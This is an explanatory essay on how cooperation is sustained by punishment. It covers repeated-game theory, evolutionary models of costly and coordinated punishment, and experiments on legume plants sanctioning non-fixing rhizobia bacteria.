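For a given warning sign, players do best with the shortest withdrawal that still deters cheating, because they suffer every punishment that a false alarm sets off. But if they can choose which evidence to act on, they do better with the rarer sign and a withdrawal twice as long. In a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce argues more generally that punishing mildly on a wider range of evidence usually wastes more, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. This resembles Becker's case for rare but heavy fines, except that the benefit comes from fewer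 false alarms.

Harsh punishment is easiest to justify when players can see everything that happens. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proves that if credible threats can sustain an outcome, it can also be sustained by threatening each player with the equilibrium that is worst for that player. The group can use the same punishment for every offence by that player. If the player is tempted to break the terms of the punishment, the others can often deter this by starting it again. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst equilibrium for either player is permanent mutual defection, so grim trigger is already the harshest credible threat. Players lose nothing by using it when nobody cheats or makes mistakes, and it sustains cooperation at lower discount factors than any shorter withdrawal.

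### Would partners carry out the threat?

A threat deters cheating only if players believe it will be carried out. Grim trigger meets the standard test of credibility, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too. But mutual defection hurts the victim as much as the cheater, so after an offence both would gain by agreeing to ignore it and cooperate again. If players expect such an agreement, cheating carries no penalty. The same objection applies to price wars. Green and Porter show that no firm gains by abandoning a price war on its own, but all the firms would gain by ending it together.

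van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, answers the objection with a punishment that benefits the victim. After cheating, the offender must cooperate for a time while the victim defects, a form of penance. With the payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.9, one round of penance costs the offender 2.7, more than the gain of 2. The victim gets 5 instead of 3, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. The offender could refuse and get 1 instead of 0, but if it then owes the penance in the next round, refusing gains 1 and loses 2.7. One round of penance works at any discount factor of at least two-thirds.

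Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, report a general theorem on sustaining cooperation when punishments are not allowed to harm both players. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium that passes a weak version of the renegotiation test. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, find a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's related proofs and repair the proof under slightly stricter conditions. The objection therefore rules out some punishments, such as pure mutual defection, but not cooperation between patient partners.

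### Communities of strangers

In a large group, a cheater may never meet the same victim again, but if every member sees everything, the whole group can punish the cheater by withdrawing cooperation. In the four-member public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens, and each member loses 12 a round once everyone stops contributing, so the threat of permanent withdrawal deters free riding if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the group grows while the pot still multiplies contributions by 1.6, the required discount factor never exceeds 0.625. Wolitzky concludes that with perfect information there is no obvious reason why larger groups should find cooperation harder. But members of large groups rarely have such information.

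Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, shows that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. The members pair up at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma and can't recognise one another. Each cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. Cheating therefore spreads through the community until it reaches the original cheater. In a group of four with the usual payoffs, this threat deters cheating if the discount factor is at least about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. In larger groups, defection takes longer to reach the original cheater, but it spreads exponentially at first, so the required discount factor rises only slowly.

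Members must also be willing to defect after meeting a defector. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that a member who meets the first defector may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the spread of defection. Kandori's solution requires a large loss from cooperating with a defector, and in large populations the required loss is implausibly large. A single mistake also ends cooperation permanently.

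Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solves both problems by making the punishment milder. In one version, a random public signal triggers an amnesty in some rounds, after which everyone cooperates again. Ellison sets the chance of amnesty so that a cheater's loss from starting an infection exactly equals its gain from defecting. A member who has already met a defector then prefers to defect, because one more infected member makes less difference once the infection has begun. This smallest deterrent penalty works even where the largest may fail because members would not carry it out. Cooperation also survives small amounts of noise, because an amnesty eventually ends each collapse.

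Wolitzky considers these results too optimistic for real societies. He and Takuo Sugaya studied anonymous populations in which each member has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always defects. In a large enough population, average payoffs fall almost to the level of mutual defection, however patient the others are. This happens because a rational member can imitate the permanent defectors, and one more defector barely changes how the rest behave. Mistakes also limit collective punishment. When a group rewards and punishes all its members together on noisy evidence, 1 − δ, which measures their impatience, must shrink almost exponentially as the group grows for cooperation to last. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky note that Kandori's model and many later ones leave out noise, and they find that community enforcement suits low-stakes relationships.

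Large groups can do better if they punish only the cheater, but to do this they need information about individuals. In Wolitzky's account, gossip can supply this information, and partners who tell each other about everyone else's standing can restore cooperation under fairly mild conditions. A cheater who can return under a new name escapes their bad reputation. To prevent this, established members can demand that newcomers cooperate for a time while getting little in return, so that a cheater gains less by starting again. According to research cited in *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020), permanent exclusion discourages members from talking about past cheating, while temporary exclusion does so less.

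### Combining withdrawal with an enforcer

Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask whether a community should also withdraw cooperation from cheaters when it has a specialist enforcer. In their model, producers choose how much to cooperate, and each producer's cooperation benefits the other producers and the enforcer equally. The enforcer can harm a cheater, though doing so also hurts him. He punishes without a salary or bonus because the producers would stop cooperating forever if he didn't, and he would lose the benefits of their cooperation.

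Adding withdrawal to an enforcer's punishment can deter cheating less than the punishment alone, because withdrawal weakens the enforcer's incentive to punish. When other producers withhold a unit of benefit from the cheater, they also withhold one from the enforcer, who is then willing to spend one unit less on punishing. If each unit he spends takes 2 units from the cheater, the group has replaced a penalty of 2 with a penalty of 1. When enforcement is this effective, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish the cheater once, as harshly as he is willing to, and for everyone to resume cooperation in the next round.

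If each unit spent on punishment reduces the cheater's payoff by less than one unit, the group should combine the enforcer's penalty with some withdrawal of cooperation. In the basic model, the best form of withdrawal is repentance, in which the cheater keeps cooperating for a round while the other producers cut back. If the group can exclude only the cheater from the benefits of cooperation, ostracism works better because it doesn't also penalise the enforcer.

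An enforcer also makes accidental collapse less likely. Under contagion, one producer's mistake is enough to start a collapse, but with an enforcer, the enforcer must also fail to respond. But an enforcer produces nothing, so a small, impatient group with a weak means of punishment does better without one. Groups gain from appointing an enforcer if they are large or patient, or if the enforcer loses little by punishing. The model leaves out the danger that an enforcer will use his power to rob the producers, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge is an important problem in practice.

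## Evolutionary models of who pays for punishing

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the enforcer punishes because he has worked out what he would lose if he didn't. Evolutionary models don't assume this reasoning. In them, strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users leave more offspring or because other people copy them. Occasionally a *mutation* gives someone a new strategy at random. A strategy lasts if mutants earn less than those already using it.

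Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, simulated this process with 1,024 players. Each player had one probability of contributing and another of punishing those who didn't. They played in random groups of five. After each round, the program replaced 2% of the players, mostly with copies of high scorers, and some copies received a new probability at random. In Hintze and Adami's approximation, selection favours cooperation when the full fine multiplied by the share of punishers exceeds the gain from cheating. This is the deterrence condition with the share of punishers in place of the detection probability, so cooperation depends on keeping enough punishers in the population.

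### The second-order free-rider problem

This example returns to the four-member public goods game, in which a cheater gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20. Groups form at random from a population of three types. Cheaters contribute nothing. Cooperators contribute everything but never punish. Punishers contribute everything, and each pays 5 tokens per cheater in its group to take 15 tokens from that cheater. The table gives average earnings for three population mixes.

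| Cheaters | Cooperators | Punishers | A cheater earns | A cooperator earns | A punisher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 15.5 | 26 | 22.25 |
| 5% | 65% | 30% | 29.3 | 30.8 | 30.05 |
| 5% | 75% | 20% | 33.8 | 30.8 | 30.05 |

When half the population punishes, a cheater loses 22.5 tokens on average, well over the 12 it gains by cheating, so cheaters decline. But cooperators who don't punish, known as second-order free riders, get the same protection as punishers without paying for it, and they gradually replace them. If mutation keeps supplying a few cheaters, this continues until punishers fall below about 27% of the population. The expected penalty is then smaller than the gain, so cheaters spread until everyone earns 20 tokens.

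If cheaters die out, punishers and cooperators both earn 32, so selection no longer acts on punishing and the share of punishers drifts by chance. Hintze and Adami found signs of this drift when punishing lowered the punisher's payoff so little, and the cheater's so much, that cheaters almost vanished. They expect populations near the threshold to alternate between cooperation and defection, because cheaters can return once drift has made punishers rare.

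Punishers also have trouble spreading when they are rare. One punisher among three cheaters receives 8 tokens from the pot and spends 15 punishing them, which leaves it with −7, while cheaters in other groups earn 20.

### Punishing those who don't punish

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson analysed this problem in groups that meet repeatedly. They considered penalties aimed only at cheaters.

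A punisher can recover its costs if cheaters contribute after being punished. In the example, the lone punisher ends the first round 27 tokens behind cheaters in other groups. From the second round on, everyone in its group contributes and earns 32 tokens a round, 12 more than those cheaters, so the punisher is ahead after three more rounds. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, a lone punisher would have to punish 99 cheaters and would need 43 more rounds to recover the cost.

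The reformed cheaters in its group also earn 32, without giving up anything to punish others. As punishers become more common, more cheaters end up in groups where someone else punishes, and the advantage of punishing shrinks. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise that if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, the behaviour may spread at first, but only to a modest frequency.

Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can become universal if members also punish anyone who fails to punish, a strategy they call *moralistic*. If one of three moralists in a group saves 5 tokens by not punishing a cheater, the other two each take 15 from that member. The member loses 30 tokens to save 5, so second-order free riders can no longer spread.

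This calculation does not include the benefit of cooperation. Suppose moralists require each member to burn 20 tokens every round. Anyone who refuses saves 20 but loses 45 in penalties from the other three members. The custom is stable, although everyone earns nothing and would earn 20 without it. Moralistic punishment can maintain any behaviour that costs less than the penalty for refusing, whether or not the behaviour helps the group, which is why the paper's title includes "or anything else".

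A rare moralist loses even more by punishing than an ordinary punisher does, because almost everyone it meets has committed an offence. The model therefore better explains how a norm can persist than how it begins. Members must also know who has punished whom, which they can't observe while nobody cheats.

### Waiting for enough punishers

Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed in 2010 that punishers coordinate by signalling that they are willing to punish and acting only if enough other members signal too. Their model also assumes that punishers lose less in total when more of them join in punishing a cheater. *Co-ordinated punishment and evolution* (Dienekes 2010), a blog post on the study, illustrates this with a sheriff who gathers a posse. Each rider runs less risk than someone who pursues the criminals alone, and the pursuit is more likely to succeed.

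Suppose signalling costs 1 token in the four-member game, and those who signal contribute and punish only if at least two have signalled. A lone signaller among cheaters loses 1 token instead of 27. If two signallers meet and split the cost of punishing the two cheaters, which is 5 tokens per cheater, each signaller earns 10 tokens in the first round and 32 in every later one. Over ten rounds, each finishes 98 tokens ahead of cheaters in groups without punishers. Punishing then spreads once about one member in 300 is willing to do it. If relatives or like-minded people tend to share groups, punishers meet often enough to spread even when they are rarer than that.

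Coordination makes punishing easier to start, but members can still free ride on punishers. If two others have already signalled, a third can stay silent and leave the punishing to them. Willing punishers therefore become common enough to form effective coalitions in many groups, but don't take over the whole population.

### Paying in advance and opting out

Members can instead pay into a punishment fund before anyone decides whether to contribute, much as taxpayers fund a police force. *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Huhh, 2018) compares this *pool punishment* with peer punishment. Peer punishers pay nothing when nobody cheats, but members of a pool pay every round. If everyone pays a fee of 2 tokens, each earns 30. A cooperator who skips the fee earns 32, so cooperators who don't pay replace those who do, even when there are no cheaters.

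But a prepaid fund makes second-order free riders visible. Before any cheating occurs, the group can see who hasn't paid and fine them as well. If that fine is certain and exceeds 2 tokens, skipping the fee loses more than it saves. Karl Sigmund and colleagues showed in 2010 that pool punishment can prevail over peer punishment when the fund also punishes those who don't pay into it. The group gains stability, but each member in this example keeps paying 2 tokens a round for enforcement that the group rarely uses.

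Huhh proposes a different solution, in which those who pay the fee are sceptics, who are more likely to contribute when more of their group have also paid. Sceptics can take over a population of cheaters if at least two arise together and the population isn't too large. The penalty must also stay below a certain size, because sceptics sometimes withhold contributions and are then penalised themselves.

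In 2007, Christoph Hauert and colleagues modelled another proposal, in which people can refuse to join the group. These *loners* receive a fixed income outside the game. If a loner earns 22 tokens while everyone else cheats and earns 20, loners take over. Once most people are loners, a few cooperators who form a group earn 32 each and spread in turn. Cheaters can exploit these cooperators, which restarts the cycle. But if punishers become common instead, cheaters can't return until the willingness to punish has been lost through drift. In Huhh's simplified version, a population of 100 with two mutants arriving at a time spends about 95% of its time cooperating.

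This works with peer punishment because punishers and cooperators earn the same when nobody cheats. With a prepaid fund that doesn't fine those who skip the fee, cooperators displace punishers and the cycle continues. Players must also be able to opt out for an income higher than mutual cheating brings but lower than cooperation brings.

### Taking turns and competing groups

*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models a game that randomly selects punishers from the cooperators in each round. The punishers split a cost equal to the total fines, so taking one token from a cheater costs them one token between them.

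If a cooperator loses as much by punishing a cheater as the cheater does by being punished, cooperation takes over a freely mixing population only when cooperators start well above half of it. When the two types are equally common, punishment lowers their average payoffs by the same amount, so cheaters keep their original advantage.

Sharing the task of punishing works better when players interact only with neighbours on a grid. In one simulation, a cheater gained 0.2 in each group for every unit it withheld, and the fine was 2, ten times the gain. When each cooperator had a 50% chance of having to punish, cooperators eliminated the cheaters. Cheating became widespread when nobody punished. It also became widespread when every cooperator punished, because those bordering many cheaters lost too much by imposing fines. For the same reason, raising the fine beyond a certain point reduced cooperation.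 In a separate simulation, Chen and colleagues gave players fixed roles as punishers or non-punishing cooperators, and cheaters beat both.

Competition between groups could also offset what punishers lose by punishing. In the earlier table, punishers earn 3.75 less than cooperators when a quarter of the population cheats but only 0.75 less when 5% does, while unpunished cheaters always earn 12 more than cooperators. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) build on this asymmetry in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. If groups with more punishers cooperate more and displace other groups, even weak competition can outweigh the small disadvantage of punishing where cheaters are rare.

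Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, similarly propose that many people are disposed to punish even when it leaves them worse off than others in their group. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, dispute that competition between groups is necessary. The disagreement matters mainly for one-off encounters, because in lasting groups a punisher may benefit from getting its own partners to cooperate.

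### The cheapest effective penalty

An outside institution can impose penalties without relying on members to punish. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) calculates how much it should spend. In the model, players choose whether to give up 1 unit to give a partner 1.8. The institution detects every cheater and spends one unit for every unit it takes from them.

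In a population of 50, cheaters earn 1.04 more than cooperators. They keep the 1 that cooperators give up, and they gain slightly relative to others by not helping a competitor. A penalty of about 1.05 is enough to keep the population cooperating 70% of the time, and the paper's formula gives 1.13 for 99%. In a population of three, the relative gain from not helping a competitor is much larger, so cheaters earn 1.9 more than cooperators, and 70% cooperation requires a penalty of 2.32.

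These figures are for players who respond moderately to differences in earnings. If players are a hundred times less responsive, so that they copy each other almost at random, the population of 50 needs a penalty of about 2.8 for 70% cooperation. A penalty that is ample for people who weigh their earnings carefully may therefore be too small for people who barely notice their losses.

A penalty slightly larger than the cheaters' advantage can also cost the institution less in total than one exactly equal to it. If players almost always copy whoever earns more, an equal penalty makes cheaters and cooperators earn the same. Their numbers then drift at random, and the institution keeps paying to punish cheaters for a long time. The slightly larger penalty makes cheaters disappear sooner. In a population of 50, Duong and Han's formulas imply that this cuts the institution's total cost by about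 half. Raising the penalty further increases the cost again.

The institution could reward cooperators instead. Duong and Han find that rewards cost less than penalties when the incentive is smaller than the cheaters' advantage, and more when it is larger. Penalties have the advantage once cooperation is common, because there are few cheaters left to punish but many cooperators to reward. Duong and Han don't model where the institution's budget comes from, and they note that funding it is itself a social dilemma.

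### Reputation when cheating is hard to see

A good reputation can also make up for what punishers lose by punishing. In *indirect reciprocity*, people help others to earn a good reputation, which leads third parties to help them. Earlier work by Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested that communities usually do better by refusing to help people with bad reputations than by punishing them. But they assumed that everyone's actions were always seen correctly. In *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, Murase (2024) allows some defections to be mistaken for cooperation.

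Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, while punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1.2 and the target's by 3. If the community only withholds help, someone with a bad reputation loses 3. Cooperation is then stable if the chance of detecting a defection is above one in three, because the expected loss exceeds the 1 saved by not helping. If people also punish those with bad reputations, the loss rises to 6 and the detection threshold falls to one in six. Withholding help alone is at least as good whenever it sustains cooperation, so punishing is useful only when the chance of detection is between one in six and one in three.

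Punishment reduces average payoffs more when reputations are assigned wrongly more often. If 5% of reputations are wrong, the average payoff from cooperation is 1.9 per exchange when the community withholds help and 1.69 when it punishes. If 35% are wrong, punishment can still make cooperation stable when people detect more than about 56% of defections, but the average payoff is then −0.17, below the zero everyone would get if nobody helped.

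Murase's model solves the second-order problem much as Boyd and Richerson's moralists do. Someone who punishes a person with a bad reputation gains a good one, while someone who helps or ignores that person gets a bad one. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1.2 but protects a reputation worth 6. The solution requires the whole community to agree on everyone's reputation. It also assumes that people always recognise punishment, even though they often miss cheating.

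### Recognition without enforcement

The physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel argue that cooperation can evolve without enforcement if individuals treat different opponents differently. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), they assume no family ties, spatial structure or explicit agreements to reciprocate, but players must recognise opponents consistently over several encounters.

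Morozov described the payoffs in the Nautilus interview *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). Two cooperators get 10 each and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who exploits a cooperator gets 20, and the cooperator loses 10. When each simulated player had a single probability of cooperating with everyone, cooperation collapsed within about 500 generations. In the new model, players belong to recognisable groups and can cooperate with some groups while cheating others. A group that many others favour earns more and spreads. Once it dominates, its members do well if they also cooperate with each other, but the society collapses if they don't.

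With these payoffs, a player who cheats everyone saves 10 per encounter but forgoes 20 whenever an opponent refuses to cooperate with them. The cheater falls behind a cooperator whom nobody refuses if more than half of the cheater's opponents refuse. Refusing saves an opponent 10, so nobody loses by punishing and the second-order problem doesn't arise. But refusal deters cheating only if players tend to refuse cheaters. If they refuse others based on appearance alone, an individual can't avoid the loss by cooperating more.

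Recognition doesn't guarantee cooperation. BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a summary of the study, shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One became almost completely cooperative and stayed that way despite new selfish mutants, while the other collapsed into selfishness. Morozov also describes longer cycles in which a new group displaces the dominant one after a chaotic transition.

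Neuroscience News' *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition* presents the result as overturning 75 years of theory in which cheaters always win. Cheaters do always win in one-off games without recognition, but strategies such as tit-for-tat were long known to sustain cooperation in repeated games. Recognition had also appeared in earlier simulations. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and used simulated evolution to train new ones. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a sequence of opening moves that identified players of the same type.

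Both kinds of recognition are vulnerable to imitation. In Morozov and Feigel's game, a mutant that looked like a member of a cooperative group but cheated the others would get 20 from each encounter, while members get 10 when they cooperate with each other. Morozov leaves this deception to future research.

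## Experiments on plants and their partner species

In a simulation, the modeller decides how well players recognise cheats. Experiments on living things can show whether real partners detect cheating and how much a cheat then loses. Many of these experiments use legumes (the plant family that includes peas, soybeans and clover) and soil bacteria called *rhizobia*.

Plants need nitrogen but can't use the nitrogen gas in the air. Bacteria called rhizobia can turn it into ammonia, which plants can use, through a process called *nitrogen fixation*. Walker, Lagunas and Gifford (2020), in *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, describe how the partnership between legumes and rhizobia begins. The roots release chemicals that attract compatible rhizobia, which respond with chemical signals of their own. The root then grows a *nodule*, a small swelling that houses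 the bacteria. There the rhizobia supply ammonia, and the plant supplies carbon compounds made by photosynthesis. A single bacterium can have millions of descendants in a nodule within a few weeks, and some of them return to the soil when the nodule dies.

Fixing nitrogen uses energy that a bacterium could spend on reproducing. If a strain stops fixing and the plant keeps feeding it, the strain saves that energy while other strains on the same plant provide the nitrogen. Harm to the plant does little to deter this, because cooperators suffer from it as much as the cheat does. The pea plants in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (Westhoek, Field and colleagues, 2017) had 183 nodules each on average. If one nodule stopped fixing, such a plant would lose about 0.5% of its fixed nitrogen, and any resulting fall in the carbon it supplies would affect all 183 nodules.

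West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, reach the same conclusion from several theoretical models. In these models, rhizobia evolve to fix much nitrogen only if plants give more resources to the nodules that fix more. Better plant growth alone does not make fixation worthwhile for the bacteria. Biologists call it a *host sanction* when a host gives less to a partner that provides less.

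### Replacing the air around soybean nodules

Toby Kiers and colleagues published the first experimental test of this idea in 2003. They used a single, normally cooperative strain on soybeans and varied the nitrogen in the air around the nodules. Comparing natural strains would not have isolated the effect of fixing nitrogen, because strains that fix little also differ from good strains in other ways. Some nodules received the usual nitrogen and oxygen, while others received argon and oxygen with only a trace of nitrogen, which cut fixation to about 1% of normal.

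The team prevented nitrogen fixation in whole plants, in one half of a divided root system, and in individual nodules. In the half-root and single-nodule experiments, each plant had both fixing and non-fixing nodules, so the plant's general health could not explain a difference between them. At all three scales, preventing fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. Bacteria that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sand.

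Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the non-fixing bacteria quadruple during the ten days of the single-nodule experiment, which is evidence against the possibility that they ran short of nitrogen themselves. The plants seem instead to have restricted the bacteria's oxygen supply. Within 48 hours, non-fixing nodules let in less oxygen and contained less of it. If the plant had first cut off their carbon, the bacteria would have respired more slowly and the oxygen level in the nodules would have risen.

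In a later soybean experiment, Kiers and colleagues set the bacteria's nitrogen fixation at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of its potential. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount of nitrogen they fixed, which suggests that the penalty grows with the shortfall. Such a penalty can deter partial cheating as well as complete defection.

These bacteria were not true cheats. In argon, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps using energy but produces hydrogen instead of ammonia. The bacteria may therefore have used much of the energy that cooperating takes, even though the plant got nothing.

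### Strains that differ in one gene

In nature, a cheat can arise when a mutation disables a gene essential for nitrogen fixation. Westhoek and colleagues imitated this by disabling one such gene, *nifH*, in a strain that lives with peas. The only other difference between the mutant and its parent was in marker genes, which let the researchers stain one strain blue and the other magenta. After five weeks, the shoots of plants with only the mutant weighed 0.32 grams, compared with 0.68 grams for plants with the parent strain.

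A plant would waste less carbon if it could keep such mutants out. This would be a form of *partner choice*, which means preferring better partners without necessarily harming worse ones. To test for this, Westhoek and colleagues gave plants fixing and non-fixing bacteria in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. At every ratio, the fixing strain's share of the nodules almost exactly matched its share of the bacteria supplied, so the plants had not kept the mutant out. But the plants responded after the nodules had formed. At three weeks, fixing nodules averaged 1.20 square millimetres in area and non-fixing nodules 0.52.

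Bacteria start fixing nitrogen only once a nodule has developed, so when they enter, the plant can respond only to their chemical signals, which a cheat can copy. Westhoek and colleagues argue that plants would lose an arms race over these signals because bacteria evolve much faster. Responding to low nitrogen output works against many kinds of cheat, including new ones. Partner choice is more effective when partners can learn from experience. For example, reef fish let cleaner fish remove their parasites and can avoid cleaners that have bitten healthy tissue.

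Plants may also be better at choosing among wild strains. In *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues (2023) tested eight wild strains, ranging from useless to highly beneficial, on *Acmispon wrangelianus*, the legume they came from. They tested each strain alone and in all 28 pairs. The more beneficial strains formed more of the nodules, and differences in growth rate outside the plant did not explain their success. A strain's success also depended on its competitor. Once the nodules had formed, sanctions gave the better strains a further advantage, both between nodules and within shared ones.

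Montoya and colleagues could not separate the effects of plant choice from those of competition between the bacteria. Their results need not conflict with the pea experiment, because a new mutant sends the same entry signals as its cooperative parent, whereas wild strains may differ in their signals as well as in how much nitrogen they fix. The plant could then screen out familiar poor partners but miss a cheat that has recently mutated from a cooperator.

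### Penalties that depend on the alternatives

In 2021, Westhoek and others tested peas again, this time with a strain that fixed nitrogen at an intermediate rate. Its nodules stayed small and white when the plant also had a better strain, but were not penalised when the only alternative was a non-fixing strain. The researchers called this *conditional sanctioning*, because the penalty depends on a strain's performance relative to others on the plant. The plant cut the carbon supply to penalised nodules before any difference in size appeared.

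In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) tested how far this comparison extends by dividing the roots of pea plants between two pots, with the best strain in one and the intermediate strain in the other. The intermediate strain's nodules were just as small as when both strains shared each pot, so the response depends on nodules across the whole root system. They also tested a strain that fixed about 67% as much nitrogen as the best one. Its nodules shrank when the best strain was present, but not when its competitor was the intermediate strain, which fixed about 43% as much as the best.

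*Managing Friends and Foes*, a study of wild and domesticated peas, measured how much nodule size depends on whether a plant has an alternative strain. When each plant had only one strain, fixing nodules were 21% larger than non-fixing ones. When plants had both strains, fixing nodules were 35% larger than in single-strain plants and non-fixing nodules were 20% smaller, which made fixing nodules about twice the size of non-fixing ones.

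Cheats face a weaker penalty when they are common. In Underwood and Poole's experiment, the more nodules the intermediate strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew, approaching the size of the best strain's. A plant with few good nodules probably can't get enough nitrogen without the mediocre ones. A victim faces the same difficulty when it would lose by carrying out a threat to stop cooperating. These sanctions may therefore hold back a rare poor strain but fail to remove one that already dominates. Underwood and Poole suggest that this could explain why poor strains persist in the wild, although they measured nodule size, not how many descendants each strain left.

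Sanctions also involve more than a reduced supply of food or oxygen. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, examined nodules of barrel medick, a relative of alfalfa. They kept the bacteria from fixing nitrogen, using a *nifH* mutant in some plants and argon in others. Fewer plant cells in the mutant's nodules contained bacteria. Penalised nodules also had less leghaemoglobin, a pigment that controls their oxygen supply, and more of the proteins that plants produce to defend themselves against disease. The bacteria showed signs of stress and began to resemble rhizobia living freely in soil. The experiment does not establish which of these changes reduces the bacteria's reproduction.

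### Comparing the loss with the gain

A sanction that halves a strain's reproduction deters cheating only if the gain from defection is small enough. This gain is the extra reproduction a strain would get by not fixing nitrogen if the plant treated it the same as before. If the gain is 30%, a sanctioned cheater leaves 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 times as many descendants as a fixing strain. The cheater would leave more descendants than a fixing strain only if the gain were above 100%.

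The argon experiments don't show how much bacteria gain from cheating, because it is unclear how much energy the bacteria in them saved. If they saved nothing, a real cheat would need a gain above 100% to do better than a cooperator. If they saved as much as a real cheat would, the measured loss of 50% already includes the gain, and cheating leaves the bacteria worse off.

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, come closer to measuring the gain from cheating. They examined nodules that contained both a fixing and a non-fixing strain and found no sign that the plant treated the two differently. In peas, bacteria that turn into the nitrogen-fixing form can no longer reproduce, so a strain can reproduce only through those that have not. The non-fixing strain had significantly more bacteria that could still reproduce.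 This suggests that cheating brings a gain, but the comparison rests on 21 observations, all made 28 days after the plants received the bacteria, and the cause of the difference is unclear.

The result can depend on when researchers count the bacteria. In nodules with a single strain, non-fixers outnumbered fixers at 28 days, although the non-fixers were smaller, a sign of starvation. In the 2021 experiments, the number of living bacteria in penalised nodules had collapsed by 56 days. An experiment that ended at 28 days could therefore make cheating look beneficial to the bacteria.

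This may explain some conflicting results. Westhoek and colleagues cite a soybean study in which a non-fixing mutant lost no fitness in nodules up to five weeks old. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand*, a review of how plants regulate their nodules, mentions similar reports from soybeans and barrel medick. Counts of bacteria can also miss differences in their condition. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, therefore examine the carbon stored in each cell as well as nodule growth. They point out that if a strain can gain by fixing slightly less nitrogen, sanctions must respond even to small shortfalls.

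If the penalty exceeds the gain, cheats should become rarer over many generations. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes an experiment by Batstone and colleagues on barrel medick. The more beneficial of the starting strains increased rapidly on all five plant lines tested, including those that were less selective. Effective sanctions would produce this result, but a strain could also spread because it is better at entering roots.

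### Nodules shared by two strains

A plant that responds to the output of a whole nodule can't penalise a cheat without also penalising a cooperator in the same nodule. Underwood and colleagues found that peas penalised shared nodules more than nitrogen-fixing nodules but less than non-fixing ones. When a shared nodule deteriorated, the cells containing fixers broke down along with those containing non-fixers. Both strains in the nodule therefore suffer the same penalty, and the cheat keeps whatever it gains by not fixing nitrogen.

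Shared nodules therefore lower the gain that a cheat needs to break even. Suppose a sanction halves the reproduction of a cheat that has a nodule to itself, but has no effect on one that shares a nodule with a nitrogen-fixing strain. The table gives the break-even gain under this assumption.

| Share of the cheat's nodules that also contain a fixing strain | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
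| 20% | 67% |
| 74% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% |

Estimates of how many nodules are shared vary widely. Westhoek and colleagues found an average of 2% in their peas and cite earlier estimates of up to 74%. *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* reports that between 27% and 100% of nodules were shared in an experiment on alfalfa, and that a poor partner thrived in some of them. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a conference abstract, reports that shared nodules are also common outside the laboratory, in wild lupines, and adds that rhizobia might escape sanctions by chemically altering the plant's metabolism.

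Westhoek and colleagues found that nodule sharing increases with the density of bacteria and is most common when the two strains are equally abundant. Their model assumes that bacteria meet at random, so the number of shared nodules is proportional to the frequency of fixers multiplied by the frequency of non-fixers. A non-fixer is therefore most likely to share a nodule with a fixer when non-fixers are rare. This means sharing gives the most protection to new cheats, which would otherwise face the strongest sanctions.

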